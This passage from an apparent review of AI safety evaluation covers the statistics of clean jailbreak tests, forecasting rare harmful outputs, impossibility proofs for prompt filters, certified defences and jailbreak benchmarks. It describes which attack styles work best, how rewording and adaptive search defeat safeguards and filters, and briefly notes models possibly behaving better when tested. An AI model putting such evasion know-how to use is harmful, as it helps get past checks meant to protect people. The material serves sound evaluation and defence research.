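Kaur uses this arithmetic to make an ordered list of claims, with the number of clean trials a developer needs before making each one. Some of the claims concern how far a result should change a reader's mind. For these, she compares the hypothesis that the model fails at some worrying rate with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate, which she treats as acceptable. A clean result is more likely under the second hypothesis, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the factor by which the odds should change.

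A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000, a worrying rate, has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in a test. A model that fails half as often has a 77% chance. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of the lower failure rate by only about 1.3. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of about 56%.

The table gives the number of independent prompts, all refused, that each claim requires.

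| Claim | Worrying rate: 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a stated bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds favouring the safer rate have doubled | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the worrying rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have risen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
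| The odds have risen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The strength of evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is safe, it should ask for evidence that raises those odds a hundredfold. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical limit. When the failure rate of concern is one in 100,000, no clean result within that limit can even double the odds. For harms that rare, she wants developers to stop building larger sets of prompts and rely on other kinds of evidence.

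Kaur is equally critical of people who dismiss such tests as nearly worthless. If a worrying model would produce a harm once in 100 requests, 520 clean trials multiply the odds in favour of the safer rate by about 14. That is strong evidence from a test that is easy to run, and Kaur considers it a larger claim than current system cards make.

She also writes that at this rate a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. The comparison is between two possible failure rates. A model that fails on 1% of requests should fail about five times in 520, and one that fails on 0.5% should fail two or three times. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it also favours the safer hypothesis, but less strongly than no failures would. The figure therefore doesn't show that a clean test can outweigh a discovered jailbreak. When the worrying rate is below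 about one in 750, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. And if the question is whether a model can produce a nerve agent recipe at all, one confirmed recipe proves that it can, however many requests it refused.

### Counting trials and failures

These sample sizes all assume independent trials, and a set of 520 prompts rarely contains 520 of them. Test writers often start from a few dozen templates and vary the details. If a model has learned to refuse a role-play about one poison, its refusal of the same role-play about another adds little information.

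Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ measures how strongly results within a template are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide as much evidence as about 274 independent ones. With 25 per template, the effective sample size falls to about 153, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2%, more than three times the original 0.57%. Grouping makes a clean result weaker evidence, but Kaur cautions that this shortcut only approximates the effect and that a proper analysis would model the grouping directly.

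Sending each prompt several times raises a similar problem. According to Kaur, the document that Anthropic published with Claude 2 in 2023 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts. This gives a useful estimate of how many prompts can produce a harmful answer. But users receive answers, and readers can't calculate from these figures what share of the answers was harmful.

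An adaptive attack is a more extreme case because each message depends on those before it. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each in response to the last refusal, has carried out one trial. A second trial needs a different person or random starting point, with nothing carried over from the first. The four outside organisations that attacked GPT-6 Astra without finding a qualifying jailbreak therefore carried out about four trials. If they worked independently and were typical of teams with their skills and resources, the formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the chance that the next such team would succeed.

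Despite that bound, a single campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts if the attackers are much more likely to break unsafe models than acceptable ones. Kaur imagines a team that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If this team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed test set aimed at a failure rate of one in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence. If the team would break 90% of models of either kind, its failure doesn't help distinguish them.

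Those percentages are invented for illustration, and real ones are hard to get. A developer can estimate the first by having the team test a model known to have the weakness. Kaur reports that companies routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting success rate. Even a published rate could mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

A test result also depends on the judge that decides what counts as a failure, which is now usually another language model. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, measured how much the choice of judge matters. In 120 conversations, a simulated user gave GPT-5.5 opportunities to deceive, and three models then graded the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.7 judged that GPT-5.5 had complied with the rules in 80% of them, Grok 4.3 in 95%, and GPT-5.5, grading itself, in 82%.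 Although their totals were close, Opus and GPT-5.5 disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations.

With 120 conversations, sampling error is about seven percentage points either way, and changing the judge moved the result by twice that. The rule of three doesn't account for differences between judges. It only bounds how often the judge flags a conversation, so a lenient enough judge can turn a poor result into a clean one.

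Readers could allow for many of these problems if developers published the details. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents, Kaur found only one result, which appears to be the Claude 2 figure, that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the nine described how far the trials depended on one another. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so her finding may be out of date for some companies. The later system card for Claude Opus 4.1 gave a margin of error. However, OpenAI's headline comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on cybersecurity jailbreaks, also published after the documents Kaur reviewed, left out the number of requests.

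### Repeated attempts

The same arithmetic applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 0.1% per attempt, that chance is 10% for 100 attempts, the 63% mentioned earlier for 1,000, and 95% for 3,000. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts will therefore probably fail against one persistent person who automates the attempts, unless something else stops them first.

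A chatbot can pass a safety test and still give a harmful answer later because its answers vary. A model chooses each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request 999 times and answer it the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this on five small models that anyone can download, using 313 plainly harmful requests and no jailbreak. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

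Part of that increase may come from errors by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests will look dangerous after 10,000 answers each. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. They also tested only small models that answer without private reasoning, so their percentages don't carry over to the leading commercial products, which also have classifiers.

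The attempts are often not independent either, and then the 63% no longer holds. An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every request has a one-in-1,000 chance of working, or that one request in 1,000 always works and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who picks a request at random and sends it 1,000 times still has only a 0.1% chance of success. Trying 1,000 different requests would give him a much better chance.

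Real models fall between these extremes. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. They estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would respond harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobia less than once in a million tries, but to one rewording of it 19% of the time. An attacker can therefore gain far more by varying the wording than by repeating the same request, and may find a wording that works by accident.

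Attempts can also affect one another in ways that help the developer. After the fiftieth refused request for a nerve agent, a monitoring system may flag the account and staff may ban it, so the attacker never reaches the thousandth attempt. But if an attacker learns from refusals, each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. The simple formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk, and developers who report a failure rate per attempt also need to explain how many attempts a person can make.

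### From test prompts to other prompts

Even a very large test with independent trials bounds the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. Suppose a developer draws 100,000 harmful requests in English and the model refuses all of them. The upper bound on the failure rate for such requests is 0.003%, and that bound would still be correct if the model answered every harmful request in Swahili.

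Kaur argues more generally that all of a model's failures could occur on prompts that the test almost never includes but users send constantly. In that case, a clean result puts no limit on how often users will see a failure. To draw conclusions about use from the test, a developer needs a linking assumption, a stated reason to think that behaviour on the test prompts predicts behaviour on the prompts users send.

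Kaur also compared two popular test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 opening messages from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On two standard measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. That is hardly surprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes, and Kaur accepts that the prompts could still be close to what attackers type. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against, and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing test sets.

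### Forecasting rare failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the Quebec research institute Mila and the University of California, Berkeley, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They first observe that a refused prompt still carries information. One prompt may have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the harmful answer and another a one-in-500 chance, but a tester who tries each once will probably see two refusals. The paper calls a prompt's chance of producing the harmful answer its elicitation probability.

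For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, researchers had a version of Claude without the usual safety training write 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. For most of the work, they calculated each prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that the model under test would respond with one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to try to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000.

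The forecast relies on a pattern in the most dangerous prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and rank the prompts by score. Among the highest scores, the score rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts it takes to find one that high. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the small group and extend it. In a group of 1,000, those ten scores cover the rise in risk from the worst prompt in 100 to the worst in 1,000, and the extended line estimates the risk from the worst in 100,000.

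The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The misses could be large, with an average error of a factor of about 50. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

A developer could use such a forecast to judge whether a model that showed no failures in a beta test is likely to show any after launch. But the method accounts only for the larger number of prompts after launch. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model, so the method still depends on the linking assumption. They also warn that fitting a line to only ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts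 happened to be in the test.

In 2026 Angell and colleagues improved one part of this by estimating the chance of any harmful answer, rather than the probability of a single sentence. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect its answers, and weight each by how likely the original model would be to give it. This takes between a tenth and a twentieth of the samples that direct counting needs, but it requires access to the model's weights. Their estimates for 30% of their reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they divided the rewordings at random, so the requests in the 70% were mostly new versions of requests they had already measured.

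OpenAI has addressed the linking problem more directly, by testing with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then did the same in real traffic after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the outcome, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

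The simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, counting only cases where the rate changed by at least half and types of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also cover. Predictions based on those prompts were correct 54% of the time. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a kind of cheating OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, which engineers might be able to reduce.

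Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, mainly because many rates hardly changed. It was more useful for the rates that did change, which developers most need to know about before release. The researchers set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least 0.003% of traffic. In a product with ten million conversations a day, a fault just below that level could still appear about 300 times daily. The simulation also reproduces what past users typed, so it is a poor guide to attacks invented for the new model.

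In all this work, testers measure failures they already know how to describe, or search for new ones without knowing how many remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session will bring a type of failure nobody has seen. It adapts a 1950s method that naturalists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they meet will belong to a new species. If the latest sightings are all of familiar species, few common ones can be left to find. A tester can reason similarly when an AI agent's latest failures are all of types the team has already recorded.

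Testers usually look at results as they arrive and stop when they are satisfied. This invalidates an ordinary statistical bound, because they may have stopped during a lucky streak. Li and colleagues construct their bound to hold at every point in testing simultaneously, so a developer can check it after each session and stop when it falls below a limit chosen in advance. It was tighter than standard alternatives on records of real coding sessions. The test sessions must still come from the same mix of tasks as real use, or from a mix that differs from it in a known way. A developer can approximate that mix for ordinary customers by sampling past sessions, but has no comparable sample of what attackers will try after they have studied the finished product.

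## Whether a guarantee is possible: theorems and certified defences

A developer can test only a tiny fraction of the prompts people could type, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even covers every pair, including pairs nobody has written down. Some researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for safeguards, while others have proved that certain guarantees are impossible. These results don't contradict one another, because they cover different inputs and rest on different assumptions.

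### Rare behaviour and the prompts that bring it back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. They give every sentence a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

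P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but the proof assumes that it stays above zero. It also assumes that the ill-behaved source remains bad whatever the prompt, and that its writing stays recognisably different from the well-behaved source's. The quantity β measures this difference per sentence.

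The attacker's prompt consists of sentences that the ill-behaved source would be much more likely to write. Each one shifts the model's weight towards that source, typically multiplying the odds by at least e^β. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 5, values within the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by about 148, and a little over four sentences make the two sources equally likely. To bring the model's average score within ε of the level assumed for the ill-behaved source, the attacker needs at most this many sentences:

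(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

With ε at 0.1, the answer is just under five. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences.

Some common precautions mean the attacker needs a longer prompt. If the developer gives the model standing instructions to behave well, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's refusals make it more likely to behave well afterwards, so the attacker has to write more to overcome them. Generating 100 answers and showing only the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence to the prompt the attacker needs.

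Wolf and colleagues tried this on a Llama 2 chat model. They couldn't separate the two sources inside it, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used the copy's output as the prompt. The chat model's behaviour got worse after a few sentences, close to the theoretical estimate of three. They also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They therefore conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to elicit.

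The theorem doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely. A tiny remaining chance of a harmful sentence isn't enough either, because the proof assumes a lasting source of bad behaviour that a prompt can strengthen. The result also concerns only the next sentence the model writes, which can be a complete failure of politeness but can't contain a nerve agent recipe, since that takes many accurate sentences. The proof covers the model alone, without classifiers or account bans.

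The theorem also bounds only the prompt's length, not how hard it is to find. To write one by the method in the proof, an attacker needs access to the ill-behaved source or a good imitation of it. A safeguard can still be useful when a short prompt defeats it, just as a combination lock is useful even though a short sequence opens it.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A developer that doesn't trust a model's refusals can put a filter in front of it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The proof concerns a filter that reads each prompt and either passes or rejects it. Its designers can send the model unlimited prompts while building it, but once in use the filter lacks full access to the model's internal numbers and must run much faster than the model. The speed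 requirement is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run, and the developer would then have to make the filter itself safe. The filter must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could reject everything.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. A person can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a long series of calculations that can't be sped up by running them in parallel. Ball and colleagues put a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and encode the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. This works only if there are many possible innocent prompts, because the choice among them encodes the message. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. The filter doesn't have time to solve it, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. A filter that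 passes 99% of innocent prompts will therefore pass about 99% of these.

This result depends on the existence of time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers generally accept but haven't proved. Ball and colleagues also prove a version under weaker cryptographic assumptions for filters that can run longer than the model, but it requires the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. They also construct models whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from safe ones. This matters where harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients, whereas a filter can more easily detect a recipe for a nerve agent.

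An attacker can produce these prompts about as fast as innocent ones, unlike the prompts in Wolf's theorem. But the proof requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, and Ball and colleagues concede that such a model may be contrived. So the proof doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT responds to prompts its classifiers cannot catch, or that attackers could easily find such prompts. Ball and colleagues answer that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, as when a thief stole more than \$60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016 through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. That is a good reason not to rely on an outside filter alone. Their result leaves open whether a filter that can read the model's internal workings would do better.

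Two papers from 2026 reach narrower impossibility results by treating prompts as points in a continuous space. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) relies on the fact that if two very smooth mathematical functions agree on even a small region, they agree everywhere. A model that exactly meets one requirement throughout a region of harmful prompts therefore cannot exactly meet a different one on harmless prompts. The theorem rules out meeting both requirements exactly, but a developer would be satisfied with coming very close. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) deals with wrappers, programs that process text on its way to a model. It proves limits for wrappers that treat similar inputs similarly and preserve the model's usefulness, but warns against concluding that defence is futile.

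### A guarantee against added words

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built a filter with a guarantee against one type of attack, in which the attacker adds tokens (words or pieces of words), often gibberish, to a harmful request. An ordinary filter they trained caught all 120 harmful requests in a test, but an automated attack cut its detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

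Their defence, called erase-and-check, deletes tokens one at a time and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the whole prompt. Suppose the request is "Give me the forbidden recipe", an attacker adds the nonsense words A, B and C, and the system deletes up to three words from the end. The filter then checks four texts:

- Give me the forbidden recipe A B C
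- Give me the forbidden recipe A B
- Give me the forbidden recipe A
- Give me the forbidden recipe

The attacker may have chosen words that get the first three texts past the filter, but the last text is the original request, which the filter flags. The same reasoning works for any three added words, including those produced by attack methods nobody has invented yet. If the attacker adds four, the shortest text still contains one of them and the guarantee no longer applies.

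The guarantee also depends on the filter recognising the plain request, and only testing can establish how often it does. Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92% of the 520 AdvBench prompts. DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained as a filter, caught all 120 of its test prompts. The proof extends these rates to every prompt with a short enough addition, but it doesn't make the tests themselves any stronger. By the rule of three, catching all 120 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.5%, and those prompts came from the same collection as the harmful training examples.

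The number of checks the filter must run depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 20-token prompt and up to six deletions, it runs seven checks if the added tokens come at the end, and 106 if they form a single block anywhere in the prompt. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, the number rises to 60,460, or about 1.3 billion for a 100-token prompt. With DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six.

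More checks also create more chances to reject a harmless request. Deleting the end of "How do I kill a process on my computer?" leaves "How do I kill". To reduce such errors, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts. It passed about 98% of safe test prompts with up to 20 deletions from the end.

The certificate doesn't cover attacks that reword a request, translate it or spread it over several messages, because deleting tokens won't restore the original. Nor does it cover plain harmful requests that the filter misses, or harmless-looking requests that lead to harmful answers. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions without any guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened texts and caught more than 90% of the attacks they tried, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt.

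*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes a newer defence that disrupts the prompt, then repairs it. It needs no access to the model's internals, so a customer could use it with a commercial chatbot. The guarantee applies only to the changes its proof covers, so a customer would need to ask for a list of them to know what is guaranteed.

### Guaranteed safe AI

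In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for guarantees about what an AI system does in the world. They point out that developers tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before better engineering theory eventually cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

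Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper bound on the chance that it won't. For a factory robot, the world model might describe how the arm and nearby workers move, and the specification might require the arm to stay half a metre from any person. Engineers already write such specifications to prevent collisions.

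It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and when, so the world model would have to include a great deal about people. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that requires finding out what the chatbot believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge all these difficulties.

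The main objection is that developers would still have to show that the world model used in the proof matches reality well enough. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes this argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also says that even a small language model is far too large for current verification tools.

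Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be reliable without being exact. An engineer who doesn't know a machine's temperature may still be able to show that it stays below 50 degrees, which may be enough to prove the machine safe. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, answers the point about size in a comment on her post. He argues that nobody would have to verify the language model itself, because it would supply a proof with each action it proposed, and a small, trusted program called a gatekeeper would check the proof. For a machine that makes DNA, the gatekeeper could allow only sequences on a list that experts had approved.

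These answers work when people can write down what is safe, but they help less with open conversation, where nobody can list the acceptable sentences in advance. Being cautious about unclear cases can block too much. A commenter in a GreaterWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* observes that a system whose world model can't distinguish safe code from code that exploits unknown flaws would have to block all code. For the same reason, a system would have to block all chemistry if it couldn't distinguish a lesson from a weapons recipe.

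Small errors in the world model add up over many steps, just as an attacker's small chances of success do over repeated attempts. If the error rate is up to 0.1% per step, the formula given by Dalrymple and colleagues assures only a 37% probability that a guarantee will hold over 1,000 steps.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped a plan to develop specialised AI for the programme because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million to mathematical tools. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity,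 where the seL4 microkernel, a formally verified operating-system core, has already withstood sustained red-teaming, including on a manned helicopter.

Verified software could protect a power station even if a chatbot helped someone attack it. But the software wouldn't make the chatbot refuse, and verifying it also involves a specification problem. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* thinks it is feasible to prove that a program behaves as its owner wants, but sees no way to prove that it will never trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server.

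### Raising the attacker's cost

A developer that can't guarantee refusal can still claim that breaking its safeguards takes more time, money or skill than most attackers have. OpenAI's stated aim for GPT-6 Astra was of this kind. Much of cryptography also relies on attacks being impractical rather than impossible. A time-lock puzzle, for example, can be solved, but it is useful because solving it takes a long time. Cryptographers can tie that difficulty to a well-defined mathematical problem studied for decades, but nobody has found a comparable basis for claims about how hard a jailbreak is.

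In Wolf and colleagues' theoretical framework, a better-behaved model takes a longer prompt to corrupt, and they suggest that limiting prompt length could act as a guardrail. But a limit of five sentences, for example, would prevent people from using a chatbot to read documents.

Developers therefore have to rely on attack records, which are easy to misread. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the effort needed to break a defence, since a cleverer or luckier attacker may need less. Developers want to claim a lower limit, and the evidence for that comes from capable attackers who try and fail. A handful of failed campaigns still leaves much uncertainty.

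To make the claim defensible, the developer needs to describe the attackers, their tools and access, how long they tried and what would have counted as success. Another team can check a claim like "Five experienced teams spent 200 hours each and obtained no usable recipe", but can hardly check "significantly more robust". The claim also needs a date, because better attack software can make the same jailbreak easier to find next year.

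The cost of finding a jailbreak also has to be high enough to deter the people the developer wants to stop. A few hundred dollars may deter a casual user but not a well-funded criminal group. And if the first successful attacker publishes the method, others can copy it for almost nothing. A developer that reports this cost should therefore also report how quickly it detects and blocks published jailbreaks.

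The time an expert would need to break a chatbot's safeguards is the wrong measure for accidental failures. Even if breaking them would take an expert many hours, the chatbot can still give dangerous encouragement to someone who tells it about suicidal thoughts.

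## Controlled experiments: the same system asked plainly and under attack

A chatbot that gives an attacker a dangerous answer might have given the same answer to a plain question. To find out whether the attack made a difference, researchers can put each request to the chatbot twice, once in plain words and once rewritten as a jailbreak. If they keep the chatbot, its settings and the grading the same, the difference between the two results should come from the attack.

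### The resilience gap

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds tests for AI systems, proposed a measure called the resilience gap in its *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* of October 2025. It is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share of safe responses under attack. If a model responds safely to 95% of plain requests and to 80% of the same requests under attack, the gap is 15 percentage points.

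A model with a smaller gap can still be less safe. A model that responds safely to 70% of plain requests and 65% of attacks has a gap of only five points, but it is more dangerous than the first model in both conditions. Readers therefore need both rates as well as the gap.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied the method to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They began with 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and rewrote them using 12 known attacks. They left one attack out of the analysis because their automated judge couldn't grade the answers properly. All the attacks were single messages that did not adapt to a model's refusals. For most kinds of harm, a response counted as unsafe if it treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave practical help with it. On average, the unsafe share rose by 7.57 percentage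 points, from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

The attacks had the most effect on topics where the models had given the fewest unsafe responses to plain requests. Unsafe responses about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about weapons of mass harm from 3.65% to 17.85%. For sexual content, where the models had done worst on plain requests, the rate fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%. A developer that reports only results from plain requests about weapons is therefore probably publishing one of the figures that an attack would change most. The violent crime baseline is imprecise because it rests on three unsafe answers out of 192, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise to one in six.

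Neither overall rate describes how models respond to harmful requests in general. Maple and colleagues chose requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely in an earlier screening, and among those they favoured the ones that most of the models had handled safely. This selection left room for an attack to make a difference, but the 11.08% also depends partly on it.

Attacks also varied widely around the average. Role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for the answer in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding the text, altering its wording or directly telling the model to ignore its rules produced unsafe responses between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, barely above the baseline. Attackers have no reason to choose the less effective attacks, so the higher figures better indicate what someone with a little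 experience would achieve.

The 2025 version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models. Comparing the two versions can't show that models became much safer within a year, because they used different models, requests, attacks and judges. The choice of models alone could account for much of the change. In the newer version, the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the 2025 figure, while the five larger ones, weighted equally, averaged about zero.

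### Models that did better under attack

Three of those larger models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons but say they can't tell from their results which ones apply. A model may fail to understand a disguised request and reply with something harmless. The judge may fail to decode a disguised answer and pass it as safe. Or the model may have learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it whatever the request.

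A model that recognises jailbreaks has some protection, but only against familiar forms. It may also refuse innocent messages that look like attacks. Maple and colleagues may test this in future by separating refusals triggered by a message's form from those triggered by its content.

Another experiment produced very different results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes a FAR.AI test covering weapons of mass harm, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every plain request. Under attack, it gave harmful help 98% to 100% of the time in every field, so the resilience gap was nearly as large as possible. It also kept almost all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

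Both results can be correct. Maple and colleagues averaged over attacks chosen to represent different types, whereas FAR.AI reported three attacks that worked on this model. Its researchers developed one of them in about 45 minutes and another in about 150. The benchmark estimates how well the model resists a mixture of familiar attacks, and the FAR.AI test shows what someone can do in an afternoon. Anyone who claims that DeepSeek's safeguards withstand adversarial users has to account for the FAR.AI result.

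The remaining attack took about 15 minutes, because somebody had already published it on social media for use against the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on V4-Pro every time without any changes. DeepSeek may have tried and failed to block the attack, or may not have tried. Either way, testing a new version against a public jailbreak before release is one of the easiest checks a developer can make, and here it would have exposed the problem. DeepSeek can't fully fix this after release, because people who have downloaded V4-Pro can keep using their copies.

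### Attacks that adapt

Researchers who propose a new defence usually test it against a list of known attacks, or against a general attack program given little computing power. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that such tests make defences look stronger than they are. The group, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to the design of each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

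The researchers mainly used existing attack ideas but applied them with more effort. Each attack ran in a loop that made an attempt, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Some loops were computer searches, and others trained a language model to write better attacks. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Two of the defences try to stop prompt injection by making the user's real instructions more prominent to the model. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Competitors found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other. The 1% figure was accurate for attacks that existed before the defence did, but real attackers can study a defence once it is finished.

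Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how little computing power that would take, so they gave the attackers plenty. Some of their methods used access to a model's internal numbers, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have. They tested each defence separately, so their results don't show how well a product with several layers of safeguards would resist attack.

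Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the commercial models Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 and later redeployed it. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open-weight model without safety restrictions wrote the adaptive and persuasive attacks, with no help from human experts. Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed.

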